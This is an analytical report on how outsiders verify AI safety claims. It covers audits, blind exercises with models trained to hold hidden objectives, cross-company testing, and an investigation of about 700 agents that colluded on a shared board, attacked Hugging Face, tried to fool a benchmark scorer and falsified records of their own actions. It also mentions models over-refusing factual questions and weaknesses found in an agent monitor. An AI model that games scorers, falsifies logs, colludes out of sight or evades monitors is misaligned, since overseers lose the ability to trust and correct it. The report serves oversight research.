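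Replications can also disagree. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study concluded that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared. A reader would have been too confident after seeing only one of the first two papers, and might have wrongly dismissed one of them after seeing both.

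Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, critiques and negative results, which now often get lost in forum threads and chat servers. The platform would also record which claims depend on which experiments, so that when an experiment failed, readers could see which claims were in doubt.

A team can also publish its task, measure and baseline before it runs a test. This prevents it from reporting only the best of twenty tests, which is why a single announced pass counted for so much more in the earlier calculation. Announcing a test takes little effort and requires no outside access, but the team still designs the test and can choose a weak baseline. For example, the monitor's builders could announce, months ahead, a comparison with a barely tuned code reader.

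Navaie's study of alignment papers shows how a public plan helps readers. Navaie had registered the plan for the full study, so anyone can see that the ten papers judged so far are only a pilot. None of the ten cited an independent check, but with so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%.

### Blind exercises

In a blind exercise, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know the right answer, which is rare in alignment research, so they can score the searchers. If each of ten models had an even chance of containing a flaw, searchers who guessed which ones did would have only about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right.

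Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind in 2025 with a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of four teams found the objective. Seth and Sankarapu cite the result as evidence for interpretability because teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the training data. But the unsuccessful team also lacked access to the model's internals, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of access helped the other teams. Marks has acknowledged that ordinary text search did well in an exercise like this.

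A better design would give every team the same data but only half the teams the interpretability tools, to test whether the tools beat simpler methods. If an unconnected group planted the flaws and ran the contest, the contest would also test whether the advantage holds elsewhere. Neither version would show that the tools can find a flaw that arose by accident, which may look quite different from a planted one.

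### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August.

Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were much too willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as making drugs and planning terrorist attacks. The finding was particularly useful for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI had released it without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Anthropic also reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, a result that didn't help Anthropic commercially.

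OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. This limited their false statements but made them less useful. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes. Anthropic's system card had covered refusals of harmful and harmless requests, but had no comparable test of factual questions. OpenAI also found that the Claude models resisted some jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models.

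A rival company has the skill to find faults in a developer's models and a commercial reason to look for them. But when two companies test each other's models, each knows the other is about to publish results too, which may make both more polite. The rival's comparisons between the developer's models and its own are also less reliable than its reports of faults, because it may have used the same tests while developing its own models.

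The exchange tested finished models, so it could confirm a developer's claim about a model's behaviour or expose a problem the developer had not reported, but it could not identify which training method was responsible.

### Government institutes and hidden test questions

Government institutes have no product to sell, but they usually depend on companies for voluntary access. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws and at first thought attackers could not use them. CAISI then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the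 user on websites where the user had logged in.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that the institute could find failures OpenAI had missed. It is weaker evidence of how often such testing finds everything important, because OpenAI had an interest in describing a successful collaboration. The UK institute's publication of Astra's simulated attacks is more reassuring, because those results were awkward for a company selling a new product.

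Outside testers can also hide their questions from the developer, so that it cannot train a model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test that took just over a minute of secure computation. It quotes three Google DeepMind researchers saying that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". However, the model may still recognise that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

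### The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and eventually hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face.

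*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the access OpenAI gave three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They first spent two days on OpenAI's premises and were then invited back twice, for six days in total. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

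The investigators' access improved over repeated visits. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so they would be a poor guide to how many agents found the shared message board but did not join the attack. On the final visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for contact with the board. Without the return visits, they would have had to rely on the first sample.

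They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had used the board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful falsifications.

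OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators did not assess the company's planned fixes or whether its usual filters would have stopped the attack. OpenAI told them the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no evidence to the contrary but could not verify this. They also could not rule out that agents had deleted messages or altered records without leaving a trace.

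Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read, so they relied on copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The AI analysts missed a large amount of data in one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One also did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously when it used stolen credentials to submit harmful code under an innocent description. They did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

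OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. It allowed 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they describe, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but this shows how dependence on access can influence a report even when the investigator refuses a fee.

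OpenAI also published a technical report on the incident and acknowledged that the outside assessment had informed its analysis, so points on which the two agree should not count as two independent findings. KJZZ reports that two of the three safety researchers the company later dismissed had helped investigate the attack, so OpenAI's staff may be less willing to talk to future investigators.

This check examined an incident rather than a safety agenda. The agents' written reasoning helped people understand the attack afterwards, so such reasoning can be informative, but a monitor reading the same text might not have stopped the attack in time.

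In a more direct test of a safety method that summer, one researcher each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks looking for ways around OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, so readers have better evidence that the weaknesses existed than that they were fixed.

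### Embedded evaluators

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could follow a model's training and investigate problems that never appear in the finished product. Both companies then tried to gain significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

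The terms Anthropic announced in October were fairly generous to METR. METR's six evaluators have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and if it removes information from a report, METR can publicly question the decision without revealing the information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

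Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of Anthropic's models remain off limits. Excluding model design could matter for safety claims. When OpenAI's Astra turned out to reveal less in its written reasoning, outsiders wanted to know whether its new design was the cause, and an evaluator who cannot examine a model's design would have trouble answering that.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish. Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant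 business with the companies they assess. Accenture could therefore lose much more than its evaluation fee if it upset Anthropic.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice.
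- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
- Transluce will spend about six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo may publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unwelcome. But Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

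Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall well short of employee-like access. The assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and they need OpenAI's involvement to speak substantively with any employee it has not approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that such work has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can offer each assessor different terms. Different terms would also make the assessors' conclusions harder to compare.

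METR seems to have been the only one of these evaluators clearly at work by December. It had desks and equipment at Anthropic by mid-October, and it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. METR's list of these reviews does not show whether the reviewers used their new access. Apollo's project at OpenAI was announced without a public start date, and no assessment under OpenAI's November agreements appears to have come out by December.

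### Auditing a company and testing its research

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a minimum for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

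On this scale, the Hugging Face investigators had unusually good evidence about one incident but were still far from level 4. They relied on OpenAI to select the transcripts and to assure them that it had not redacted any. But they made their own estimate of how complete the records were, and found that most transcripts seemed to be missing a small part of the agent's activity.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. The same rule would be useful for research claims. OpenAI's announcement that models could barely control their written reasoning went out of date within six months. If the company had limited the claim to the models it had tested, readers would have known not to rely on it when Astra arrived.

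A company can pass an audit of its conduct without showing that its safety methods work. An auditor might confirm that the company ran its backdoor monitor on every session, investigated every alert and reported the results to its board, yet the monitor could still miss half of the backdoors. A company can also break its own safety rules while its researchers develop an excellent monitor.

thezvi complains that none of the four assessments at OpenAI will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to its promises, but it matters less to a reader who wants to know whether a research agenda works. Apollo plans to test whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its developers. This bears directly on the case for reading models' chains of thought, and Apollo will be able to test it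 on unreleased frontier models.

Outsiders who evaluate a method from inside a company are also the only ones who might learn whether it reduces risk in practice. They could count how often the backdoor monitor raises an alert in real sessions and how many alerts staff have time to investigate. They would still need another way to find the backdoors the monitor missed.

Navaie proposes a code of conduct for alignment research with eight principles, including independent verification and an explicit account of remaining uncertainty. Under the code, claims should have stronger evidence the more harm would follow if they were false. Journals, funders and companies could apply the code's scoring system to a paper. The code also has four levels of disclosure for work that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish in full.

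In a trial on eight alignment papers, agreement on the scores was fairly high, at 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This shows that people can apply the scoring system consistently, but not that papers with higher scores are more likely to be right. The code is meant to make claims easier to check, but somebody would still have to check them, and Navaie does not claim that it can certify a system as safe.

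### What tests of behaviour cannot establish

Most of these checks involve watching what a model does. One success is enough to prove that a model has a dangerous ability. But as Seth and Sankarapu argue, watching a model cannot verify that it has no hidden goal. A model that conceals its goal perfectly passes as often as a model without one, so each pass leaves the reader's odds unchanged.

The argument is weaker if the concealment is imperfect. If the model slips up in 1% of tests, independently each time, 300 tests have a 95% chance of exposing it at least once. A long series of clean results is then real evidence. But a model that recognises all 300 as tests may not slip up in any of them, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

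Very rare failures are hard to rule out even for a model that hides nothing. After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure, all representative of real use. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

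The access to models' internals that Seth and Sankarapu recommend would also let outside evaluators compare a model before and after safety training. The comparison might show whether training removed a hidden goal or taught the model to conceal it. But outside evaluators rarely get that access. Of the four organisations now working with OpenAI, only Goodfire has the announced task of analysing models' internals, and it will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.
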